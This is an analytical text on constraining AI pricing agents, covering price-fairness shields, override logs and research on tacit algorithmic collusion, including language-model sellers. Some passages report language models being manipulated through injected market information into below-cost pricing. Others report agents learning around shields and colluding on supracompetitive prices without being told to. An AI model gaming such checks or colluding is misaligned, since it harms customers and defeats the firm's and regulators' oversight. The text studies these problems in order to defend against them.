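| 1 | 6.18 and 5.18 | 4% | +0.28 | −0.65 | −0.82 | −1.20 |
| 0 | 6.40 and 6.40 | 1% | +0.11 | −0.68 | −0.93 | −1.50 |

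Group 2 loses under every limit, and loses more as the limit tightens. Group 1 gains, but it gains less than half as much from a maximum gap of 1 as from a maximum gap of 2, because under the tighter limit the seller nearly stops trying to sell to group 2.

Total welfare follows the pattern Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei found for linear demand, where a little price fairness raises welfare but too much can leave it lower than having no rule. Here, welfare is slightly higher with a maximum gap of 4 than with no limit, and clearly lower with a maximum gap of 2.

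Whether the rule helps or hurts the people it is meant to protect depends on why group 1 pays more. The rule helps group 1 if its members pay more because they have few other places to shop, but it hurts the poorer group if group 1 pays more because it is richer. Strack and Yang (2025) likewise note in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* that the group with higher valuations in their model could be either the advantaged or the disadvantaged one.

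In this model, the seller knows what each customer is willing to pay. The law requires that two groups of customers who cost the same to serve face the same distribution of prices. The seller can comply and still tailor its prices by pairing each customer from one group with a customer from the other and charging both the same price. Suppose the groups are equally large and serving a customer costs nothing. For a pair with valuations of 6 and 8, the most profitable price is 6, and both buy. For a pair with valuations of 3 and 8, a price of 3 brings in 6 from two sales, while a price of 8 brings in 8 from one. The seller therefore charges 8, and the customer who would have paid 3 doesn't buy.

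Under the most profitable plan, customers with the lowest valuations drop out of the market. Strack and Yang find that both groups can gain from the rule, but the advantaged group may gain more. They also examine a stricter rule that requires both groups to be equally likely to buy and to pay the same prices when they do. The stricter rule raises the surplus of the group with higher valuations and lowers that of the other group, so tightening a rule doesn't reliably make it more protective.

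A replacement rule that can only lower prices ensures that nobody pays more, but only if the agent trained without the shield. It turns that agent's prices of 6.54 and 2.00 into 4.00 and 2.00. An agent that trains behind this shield will learn to propose 3.76 for group 2 and anything above 5.76 for group 1, and the shield will then post 5.76 and 3.76. By the argument behind the theorem of Oh and colleagues, the best result is the same for every replacement rule that leaves permitted prices unchanged.

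Projection has the same problem. Adding it to an already trained agent gives prices of 5.27 and 3.27. An ideal agent trained with the projection would charge both groups 0.49 more. The seller would gain less than 0.04 per period, while customers would lose about 0.50 of surplus.

To protect group 2, the firm has to build that protection into the limit, for example by capping group 2's price. If that price may not rise above 2.00 and the gap between the two groups' prices may not exceed 2, the best permitted prices are 4.00 for group 1 and 2.00 for group 2, which earn 4.72 per period. But selling only to group 1 at 6.54 earns 4.88, so a seller that is free to stop serving group 2 would do so.

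### Prices that pass every check and still do damage

A shield with a maximum gap of 2 will let an agent charge everybody 1.00. Equal prices leave no gap to correct, even though revenue falls to about 1.72 per period. An agent is unlikely to learn such prices from sales, but someone might trick a language model into setting them.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tested a defence against such manipulation. In their simulation, two sellers compete for 300 rounds, and a language model sets each seller's prices. Each unit costs 1.00 to supply. The manipulation affects only the information one of the models receives. The defence gives that model three rules: never price below cost, never change the price by more than 15% in a round, and stay between 1.00 and 2.50. A program moves any price that breaks these rules back into the permitted range.

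The table converts the study's profit index into profit per round, averaged over both sellers. On this scale, sellers earn 0.22 when each chooses its best one-period price and 0.34 when they maximise their joint profit. The manipulated columns show the study's main test case.

| Model | No manipulation, no defence | Manipulation, no defence | Manipulation with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B | 0.21 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
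| Llama 8B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.10 | −0.21 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The defence stopped the heavy losses, but in most cases it left the sellers with almost no profit, because the price floor allows them to sell at cost. With Haiku 4.5, the defence made things worse. Lee and Park tested the instructions and the enforcement only together, so it isn't clear which caused the harm. The models tested are all older, and the exact figures may not carry over to current ones.

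A floor under one seller's price also does little for the market. In the undefended tests with two sellers, when the manipulated seller cut its price, its rival's price fell 83% to 99% as much. The rival has no floor of its own, and it earns less whenever it follows the cut. Customers benefit while prices are low, but the simulation doesn't cover what happens if a seller goes out of business.

Cleaning the market information before the model read it worked better in this test. With GPT-4o, it brought profit back to 0.23. The band also changed prices when nobody was manipulating anything. In one set of runs with Qwen 7B, the band raised profit from 0.05 to 0.32, close to the joint maximum, so it was not a neutral safety measure for customers.

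### No time to check, or no price to permit

Checking a price gap takes almost no time. Looking ahead is much slower, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the Snake experiments, the shield could look 17 moves ahead in under a second. At 20 moves, the slowest cases took about 3 seconds, and close to 30 moves the average was more than 10 seconds. Könighofer and colleagues saved time by analysing only the positions the game was about to reach, and doing this between decisions. A shop that changes its prices once a day can run the analysis overnight, but a website that quotes a price on every click has much less time.

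The method has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so the agent needs a safe action to take while it waits. For a shop, that usually means keeping the old price, provided it is still legal.

In *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response*, Shang, Mehrabi and colleagues (2026) avoid correcting prices at posting time. They argue that repeated projection can make learning unstable, that penalties don't guarantee permitted prices, and that solving an optimisation problem inside the training loop takes too much computation. Their system learns a small collection of permitted price schedules, and a neural network mixes them using information such as the weather forecast.

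The same method works for a price gap. Suppose the collection holds the pairs (6.00, 4.00) and (3.00, 3.00), and the network gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The posted prices are then 5.10 and 3.70, with a gap of 1.40. If all the pairs satisfy the limit, their weighted average does too, provided the permitted set is convex. The method would fail for the earlier rule that allows a discount of zero or at least 10%, because that set is not convex.

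Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose an emergency ceiling limits the price to 7.19, the shop's policy forbids selling below cost, and the wholesale price jumps to 7.50. No price satisfies both rules, so a standard projection program will report that it found no solution. The outcome then depends on the surrounding software, which might keep yesterday's price or, worse, pass on the agent's proposal.

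When the permitted set is empty, the Snake shield allows the least risky move. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* searches for a safe action near the proposal and switches to a separately trained fallback policy if it finds none. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) also uses a default policy. It is probably better for the shop to decide in advance that the law outranks company policy. The shield can then post 7.19 and lose 0.31 per unit, or take the product off sale and alert a manager, who can check whether the law's exception for higher costs applies.

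### What override logs reveal

As the battery experiment showed, a seller can't tell from posted prices alone how often a shield overrides the agent, so the seller has to log the agent's proposals too. Each entry should also include the replacement price, the state, the rule that applied and the version of the agent.

The number of overrides is hard to interpret if the agent isn't charged for them. Aliasing can lead an agent to propose forbidden gaps in nearly every period, even when it has no reason to prefer them. A charge makes the log more useful. With a charge of 1, the earlier calculation predicts overrides in about 16% of periods, or 5 per season. If periods are roughly independent, a season with 12 would be more than three standard deviations above the expected number, which would be a good reason to check for a change in demand or a fault in the data.

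Repeated corrections in the same direction can be valuable market information. In the storm example, the agent would keep proposing about 9.16 for group 1, and the shield would keep posting 7.19. At that price, 94% of group 1's customers want to buy, compared with 75% before the storm. The seller can't raise the price further, but it can order more stock.

The log should also record permitted prices that exactly equal a limit. If a manipulated model proposes a price of 1.00 when the floor is 1.00, the shield does not override it, so the price would not appear in a log that records only corrections.

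Before replacing or switching off a shield, the seller can check the logged proposals against the rules to see how often the agent would have broken them. This approximates the Snake test without charging any customer a forbidden price. The count understates the problem when prices affect later periods, because an agent without a shield would soon reach states that the log doesn't contain.

A regulator or a court may ask for a firm's logs, and if they show thousands of attempts by the agent to overcharge the same group, the firm will have to explain why it didn't retrain the agent.

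Some harm gets past the shield because nobody wrote a rule against it. Shperberg and colleagues store each catastrophic mistake, as a pair of state and action, in a table that many agents share, so that once one agent makes a mistake, none can repeat it. A retail chain could do the same with prices that caused a scandal in one shop, but a single entry would cover very little. The agent could still post nearly the same prices once the stock changed by one unit, so somebody has to turn the incident into a general rule.

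That person also has to find the right cause. Shperberg and colleagues point out that the fatal mistake can come many steps before the visible damage. They assume that the agent immediately learns which action was to blame, but sales data don't show this. In the earlier model of resentment, customers leave after nine periods with a gap of 4.54, and blocking only the ninth price would be too late to repair most of the damage.

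## Harms that no check on a single price can catch: collusion between pricing agents

When several sellers use pricing agents, each agent may learn that cutting its price only makes its rivals cut theirs too. The agents may then all keep their prices high, and customers pay more. They can do this without exceeding a maximum price gap, breaking an emergency ceiling or using personal data, so a shield that checks each price separately will allow every price.

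This section is about separate pricing agents that exchange no messages and have no instructions to collude. California's AB 325 and the laws on rent-setting software deal instead with programs that competitors share.

### The competitive price and the monopoly price

The two-group market has only one seller, so nobody can collude in it. Most research on collusion uses a market with two sellers of similar products. Each unit costs the seller 1.00. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1's share of the customers is

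q₁ = e^((2−p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2−p₁)/0.25) + e^((2−p₂)/0.25) + 1),

where the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1)·q₁.

If each seller picks its best one-period price given the other's price, both end up at 1.473. This is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing only its own price, and it serves as the competitive benchmark. A monopolist that owned both shops would charge 1.925. Each seller earns 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. Any price above 1.473 is supracompetitive, and researchers measure how far above with a collusion index:

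(p − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473).

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Some studies use profits instead of prices in the same formula.

High prices are hard to sustain because each seller is tempted to undercut. If one charges the monopoly price of 1.925, the other can cut its price to about 1.66 and earn 0.412 that period, a gain of 0.074. But if both then charge the competitive price for one period, the seller that cut earns 0.115 less than it would have at the monopoly price. Because this loss exceeds the gain, a credible threat of one period of competitive pricing is enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

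A shield can't detect such a threat. While neither seller cuts its price, the posted prices don't reveal what would happen if one did. The price level isn't conclusive either. A price of 1.78 is well above the competitive level here, but it would be the competitive price if both sellers' costs rose to 1.35. To distinguish collusion from higher costs, a shield would need to know the demand curves and both sellers' costs.

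### Where the worry comes from

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put two Q-learning agents in this market. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), each agent chose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and remembered only the last price each seller had charged, which gives 225 states. The agents tried random prices often at first, then less and less often.

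The agents' profits settled about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut too, and both prices soon climbed back. They interpreted this as a reward-punishment scheme, which made the result important for competition policy because high prices backed by retaliation resemble cartel behavior.

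The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark and colleagues studied in 2024. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports that margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted pricing algorithms, and didn't change significantly when a station adopted one alone. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) object in *Beyond Human Intervention* that such studies can't separate collusion from the effect of better pricing models introduced at the same time. The result for stations that adopted alone partly weakens this objection, since better models should have raised their margins too, but margins don't show how the programs responded to one another.

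A problem with the simulations is that Q-learning agents needed about a million periods to settle, which is more than a century if prices change hourly. Frick cut this to about 50,000 periods, or about six years, by using soft actor-critic, the algorithm from the two-group market. The average profit gain was also smaller, at about 30% of the way to monopoly profit.

Collusion is also harder to reach when the agents differ. Grondin and colleagues found that simple agents with different learning settings rarely all earned supracompetitive profits. Somewhat more complex agents, which also modelled their rivals' behaviour, could all earn them. Differences between firms' software therefore don't reliably prevent collusion.

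### Do the agents really punish price cuts?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the same market, then switched off learning and tested their behavior. The average collusion index was 0.67.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one agent to cut its price for one period | The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and both returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006 |
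| Force one agent to *raise* its price to 1.925 | The rival cut its price in 960 pairs, and prices then recovered in the same way |
| Pair an agent with a program that keeps prices high until the first cut and then punishes forever | 77% of agents cut their price within four periods |
| Pair agents from different training runs | The collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |
| Calculate an agent's best long-run plan against its frozen partner | The plan raised profit by 17.5% on average |

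The third row is the hardest to reconcile with deterrence. The program would have kept prices high indefinitely, but most of the agents gave that up.

The recovery after a cut has a simpler explanation than punishment. Once learning stops, the last two prices determine the next two, so every sequence of prices must eventually repeat. In each of 914 pairs of agents, all 225 possible starting points led to the same price or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered from any cut or increase.

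The original test gave the same result as before. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, because the average gain of 0.035 was much smaller than the later loss of 0.208. But a seller doesn't have to return to its old policy after one period. The best plan anticipates the partner's reactions and may keep deviating, and in all but one pair at least one agent could profit from such a plan. In five pairs trained for longer, under Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%.

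Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the agents stop exploring before they discover a better plan. Their tests show convincingly that the drop and recovery alone don't prove deterrence. The tests don't rule out that retaliation helps keep prices high during learning, when an agent tries one price at a time and usually loses money by cutting, and they acknowledge that retaliation may deter such naive cuts. Their results also apply only to agents that use a lookup table.

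The neural networks that Frick trained give some support to the punishment account. One-period price cuts were unprofitable in 36% of the cases tested, but this is weak evidence by itself because the figure was already 41% early in training, when prices were still near the competitive level. A map of one pair's policies is more persuasive because it shows that the agents' response depended on what the rival had done. Both agents returned to high prices after a small deviation but settled near the competitive price after a large one.

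Agents can also keep prices high without any retaliation. Frick found that PPO reached more than 80% of the possible profit gain in about 5,000 periods simply by charging high prices whatever the rival did. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, describe another route, in which firms choose how fast their agents learn. Each agent in their model steadily shifts from a high price to a low one and can't make threats. If x is the probability that firm 1's agent charges the high price, the probability y for firm 2's agent falls in their example at the rate

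(γ₂/2)·(2 − x),

where γ₂ is firm 2's learning speed. As x falls, 2 − x grows, so y falls faster too. A firm whose agent cuts prices quickly therefore loses a high-priced rival sooner. If γ₂ is 1, firm 1 does best with a speed of about 0.91, even though it could choose any speed it liked. Prices always reach the competitive level in the end, but customers pay more while they wait.

These accounts call for different remedies. If threats keep prices high, a regulator can look for retaliation and make firms retrain their agents not to retaliate. If prices depend on the agents having trained together, retraining one of them or bringing in a new competitor might break the pattern, but this would probably have to be repeated. When Calvano and colleagues paired agents with new partners and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands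 of periods. If agents charge high prices unconditionally or learn slowly, there is no threat to remove, and a remedy has to act on prices, profits or the market.

### Charging an agent for retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose a penalty on retaliation, which they call CURB. The reward for agent j becomes

rⱼ − λ · ‖πⱼ(· | rival cut) − πⱼ(· | rival cooperated)‖.

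Here rⱼ is the agent's profit and λ is the strength of the penalty. The two πⱼ terms are the agent's probabilities of choosing each price, one after its rival has cut its price and the other after its rival has kept its price high. The bars stand for the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0, when the probabilities are the same in both cases, to 1, when the agent never uses any of the prices from one case in the other.

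Suppose an agent charges 1.80 with probability 0.9 and 1.50 with probability 0.1 after its rival cooperates. After the rival cuts its price, those probabilities change to 0.2 and 0.8. The distance between the two distributions is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. If λ is 0.2, the agent loses 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 per period, on a scale where monopoly profit is 1. In practice, the program counts a rival's price as a cut if it is below the median of recent prices, and it estimates the probabilities from the last 500 periods.

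The main theorem covers two players with a finite set of prices and bounded profits. It also assumes that:

- the cooperative prices involve no randomness;
- the agents' policies don't change over time;
- the program measures the distance exactly;
- the program labels price cuts accurately enough.

The theorem concerns "simple penal codes", which are equilibria with one planned path of prices for normal times and another to punish each player that deviates. The proof has three steps:

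1. If only the threat of punishment stops a seller from cutting its price, its future profit must fall by some amount Δ after a cut.
2. This loss comes from the other agent's change in behaviour, so the distance must be at least ε = (1 − δ)Δ/R, where δ is the discount factor and R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible profit per period.
3. If the punishing agent instead behaved after a cut as it does after cooperation, it would save at least λε per period and lose at most R. When λ is above R/ε, it therefore gains by giving up the punishment.

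When λ is high enough, no penal code with a real punishment is a stable outcome of learning. Errors in labelling price cuts raise the λ required.

The third step may not hold for Q-learning, because it assumes that the agent compares whole policies, including ones that would avoid the penalty. A Q-learning agent compares individual prices, and the penalty in a given period is the same whichever price it picks. The paper's algebra shows that a constant penalty leaves the ranking of prices unchanged, so a collusive policy could remain stable.

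The tests also used much weaker penalties than the theorem requires, with the strongest at 0.5. In this market R is about 1 on the same profit scale, and ε can't exceed 1, so λ has to be at least about 1, and about 3 to rule out a permanent switch from monopoly to competitive prices.

The theorem doesn't guarantee competitive prices even where it applies, because two agents that always charge the monopoly price incur no penalty. Sivachandran and Paleja therefore add "belief injection", which gives each agent five invented experiences every 100 periods. In each experience, the agent cuts its price and its rival doesn't respond. The program calculates the profit from each cut using the demand formula, which a real seller would have to estimate.

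With Q-learning, the combination cut the profit-based collusion index from 0.88 to 0.003 at a λ of 0.2, and both agents charged almost exactly 1.473. A λ of 0.05 did little, and 0.10 helped partly. With three sellers, a λ of 0.2 was only partly effective, but 0.5 brought the index close to zero. Every λ tested also greatly reduced collusion between deep Q-networks, which replace the table of values with a neural network.

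### Does the penalty work if there is no real punishment?

In a penal code, neither agent can gain by deviating, because the code is an equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso find that at most one of their 1,024 pairs meets that condition, and if they are right, the theorem loses most of its relevance. Sivachandran and Paleja treat the link between Q-learning and penal codes as a modelling assumption, and leave open whether their method would detect collusion that works differently.

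The method might still work. Almost all the audited agents lowered their prices after a rival's cut, so the penalty has a response to measure, whatever its cause. Belief injection also supplies the experience of a profitable price cut, which the audited agents lacked.

When Sivachandran and Paleja tested the parts separately, the penalty alone reduced collusion partly and belief injection alone hardly at all. Only the combination brought prices down to the competitive level. This suggests that prices stay high partly because agents retaliate and partly because they lack experience. But the penalty also lowers the recorded value of the prices an agent has just used, which may reduce collusion unintentionally by pushing the agent to try others. An experiment that applied the same penalties at random times would help to separate these explanations.

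A stronger concern is that the penalty also discourages ordinary competition. If a rival cuts its price from 1.473 to 1.40, the best one-period response is to drop to about 1.44. For an agent that doesn't randomise, the distance between always charging 1.47 and always charging 1.44 is 1, which is the maximum and the same as for a full price war. The simulated market never changes, so agents at the competitive price have no reason to react to each other. But in a real market with sales and changing costs, a firm would be penalised for matching a discount.

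A shield that stores rivals' past prices would have the same problem. It could block any price cut that follows a rival's cut, but that would also block much of normal competition.

### Prompts, damages and a new seller

Language models can collude without a long period of training. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, builds on experiments by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, who had GPT-4 agents set prices in the same two-seller market. The GPT-4 agents quickly reached supracompetitive prices without being told to collude. When the researchers inserted concerns about price wars into an agent's written plans, its prices rose, so the prospect of retaliation does seem to affect the prices that language models set.

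Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and two prompts. Both included an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The "protective" prompt also included a warning not to undermine profitability, while the "undercutting" prompt included a reminder that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Garra ran each prompt 21 times for 300 periods. Over the last 50 periods, average prices were above 1.473 in 76% of runs with the protective prompt and 29% with the undercutting prompt.

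Garra then tested three remedies, with seven runs per prompt for each remedy and for the comparison group.

| Remedy | Competitive price | Price, protective prompt | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price | Price, undercutting prompt | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.473 | 1.730 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.473 | 1.582 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 | −0.04 |
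| Expected damages | 1.473 | 1.508 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 | −0.09 |
| New seller | 1.389 | 1.325 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 | −0.57 |

The warning told agents that a regulator was monitoring the market and might step in or penalise sustained high prices. It cut the index by more than half under the protective prompt, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of the seven runs. Under the undercutting prompt, prices were slightly higher with the warning, though with so few runs this could be chance.

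For the damages, Garra reduced the profit that each agent saw to

π − φX.

Here π is the seller's actual profit and φ is the chance that the regulator detects the overcharging. This chance starts at 2% and rises once the average collusion index over 25 periods exceeds 0.2. X is the seller's accumulated liability. Each period, X equals 90% of its previous value plus 15% of the new overcharge. The overcharge is the amount by which the price exceeds 1.473, multiplied by the number of units sold.

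With 100 potential customers, two sellers that always charge 1.925 each earn 33.7 per period before damages and 17.4 after them, less than the 22.3 they would earn by competing. But milder collusion, at a steady price of 1.65, earns each seller 28.9 before damages and 26.9 after, still about 20% more than competing. The agents nevertheless ended up at 1.508 on average. They didn't know the formula, and their written plans gave no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Better-informed or more capable agents might find the moderate prices at which collusion remains profitable.

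The new seller set a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 each period. Its presence lowers the competitive price for the other two to 1.389, so part of the drop in prices is ordinary competition. Under the protective prompt, prices fell by 0.405, and the lower competitive price accounts for only 0.084 of that. But a regulator can't easily introduce such a seller, and the existing sellers might not accept prices below the competitive level for long.

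These results favour changing payoffs or the market over adding a warning, but seven runs per group are too few to measure the differences precisely. The choice of prompt also had a larger effect than the warning or the damages. With no remedy in place, switching from the protective to the undercutting prompt lowered the index by 0.74, while damages lowered it by 0.49 under the protective prompt. However, the seller writes the prompt and has a strong incentive to choose the more profitable version.

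The experiment also casts doubt on whether responsiveness to a rival's price is a sign of collusion. Agents with the undercutting prompt charged less than agents with the protective prompt, even though they reacted about twice as strongly to their rival's last price. A penalty like CURB's might therefore punish the more competitive agents more heavily.

### Hiding rivals' prices

Parts of a pricing system other than the prompt can also affect collusion. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied the information that agents received in the two-seller market, with five runs per version. Agents built on Gemini 3 Flash that saw the full history of both sellers' prices charged close to the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the collusion index, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. The index fell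 to 0.13 with an agent that combined both changes and set a range of prices only once every 50 periods.

Hiding a rival's prices was a less reliable protection when the agents differed. In another market, the cheapest seller wins every customer, each unit costs 0.10 and customers pay at most 0.36. When two different agents could both see each other's prices, the market price averaged 0.36 over the last 100 periods. When only one could, it averaged 0.26, about twice the highest competitive price of 0.126. The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices worked, and it earned 71% of the profit. These were single runs, so they don't show how often this happens.

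Hiding rivals' prices from Q-learning agents can even backfire. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite an experiment in which agents that remembered only their own last price could collude with partners they had never encountered. Many shops also post their prices publicly, so a platform that withheld its data feed couldn't stop a seller from looking at a rival's website.

More sellers don't guarantee lower prices. Bichler and colleagues ran a market with four language-model agents, and from period 74 all four charged the maximum price of 0.36. The new seller in Garra's test helped lower prices because it kept its own price low regardless of what the others charged. Another learning agent might have colluded with them instead.

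Bichler and colleagues argue that regulators should assess the whole deployed system, because the same model can compete in one set-up and sustain high prices in another. They recommend testing agents with different information, memory, update schedules and opponents. They also want firms to log the model version, the instructions, the data the agent saw, the prices it recommended and any human overrides. A shield's log of proposals and corrections would cover only part of this record.

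### What a price ceiling could do

A shield can limit the harm from collusion by capping prices, although it can't detect the collusion itself. With a ceiling of 1.60 in the two-seller market, the collusion index can't rise above 0.28, however the agents behave. If only one seller has a ceiling, set at 1.473, the other seller's most profitable price for a single period is also 1.473.

A price ceiling is difficult to set. If both sellers' costs rise from 1.00 to 1.35, the competitive price rises to about 1.78. A ceiling fixed at 1.473 would then cut the margin on each unit from 0.47 to 0.12, and a seller with rent and wages to pay might close. A looser ceiling avoids this but still allows some collusion, and it gives the agents a price they could settle on. The four agents that charged 0.36 don't show whether a legal ceiling would have that effect, because 0.36 was also the monopoly price.

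Other limits can make collusion easier, as the price band in Lee and Park's test may have done for one language model. A price floor and a limit on the size of price changes both restrict how far a seller can undercut its rival.

Calculating the damages that Garra tested requires the same information as setting a tight ceiling, because the formula measures overcharges from the competitive price. A regulator that knew this price could require a shield to enforce it. Damages are less restrictive if the estimate is wrong, since a seller whose costs have risen can charge more and pay the damages, while a shield would block the price. Damages also discourage high prices whether the agents reached them through threats, slow learning or a failure to explore.
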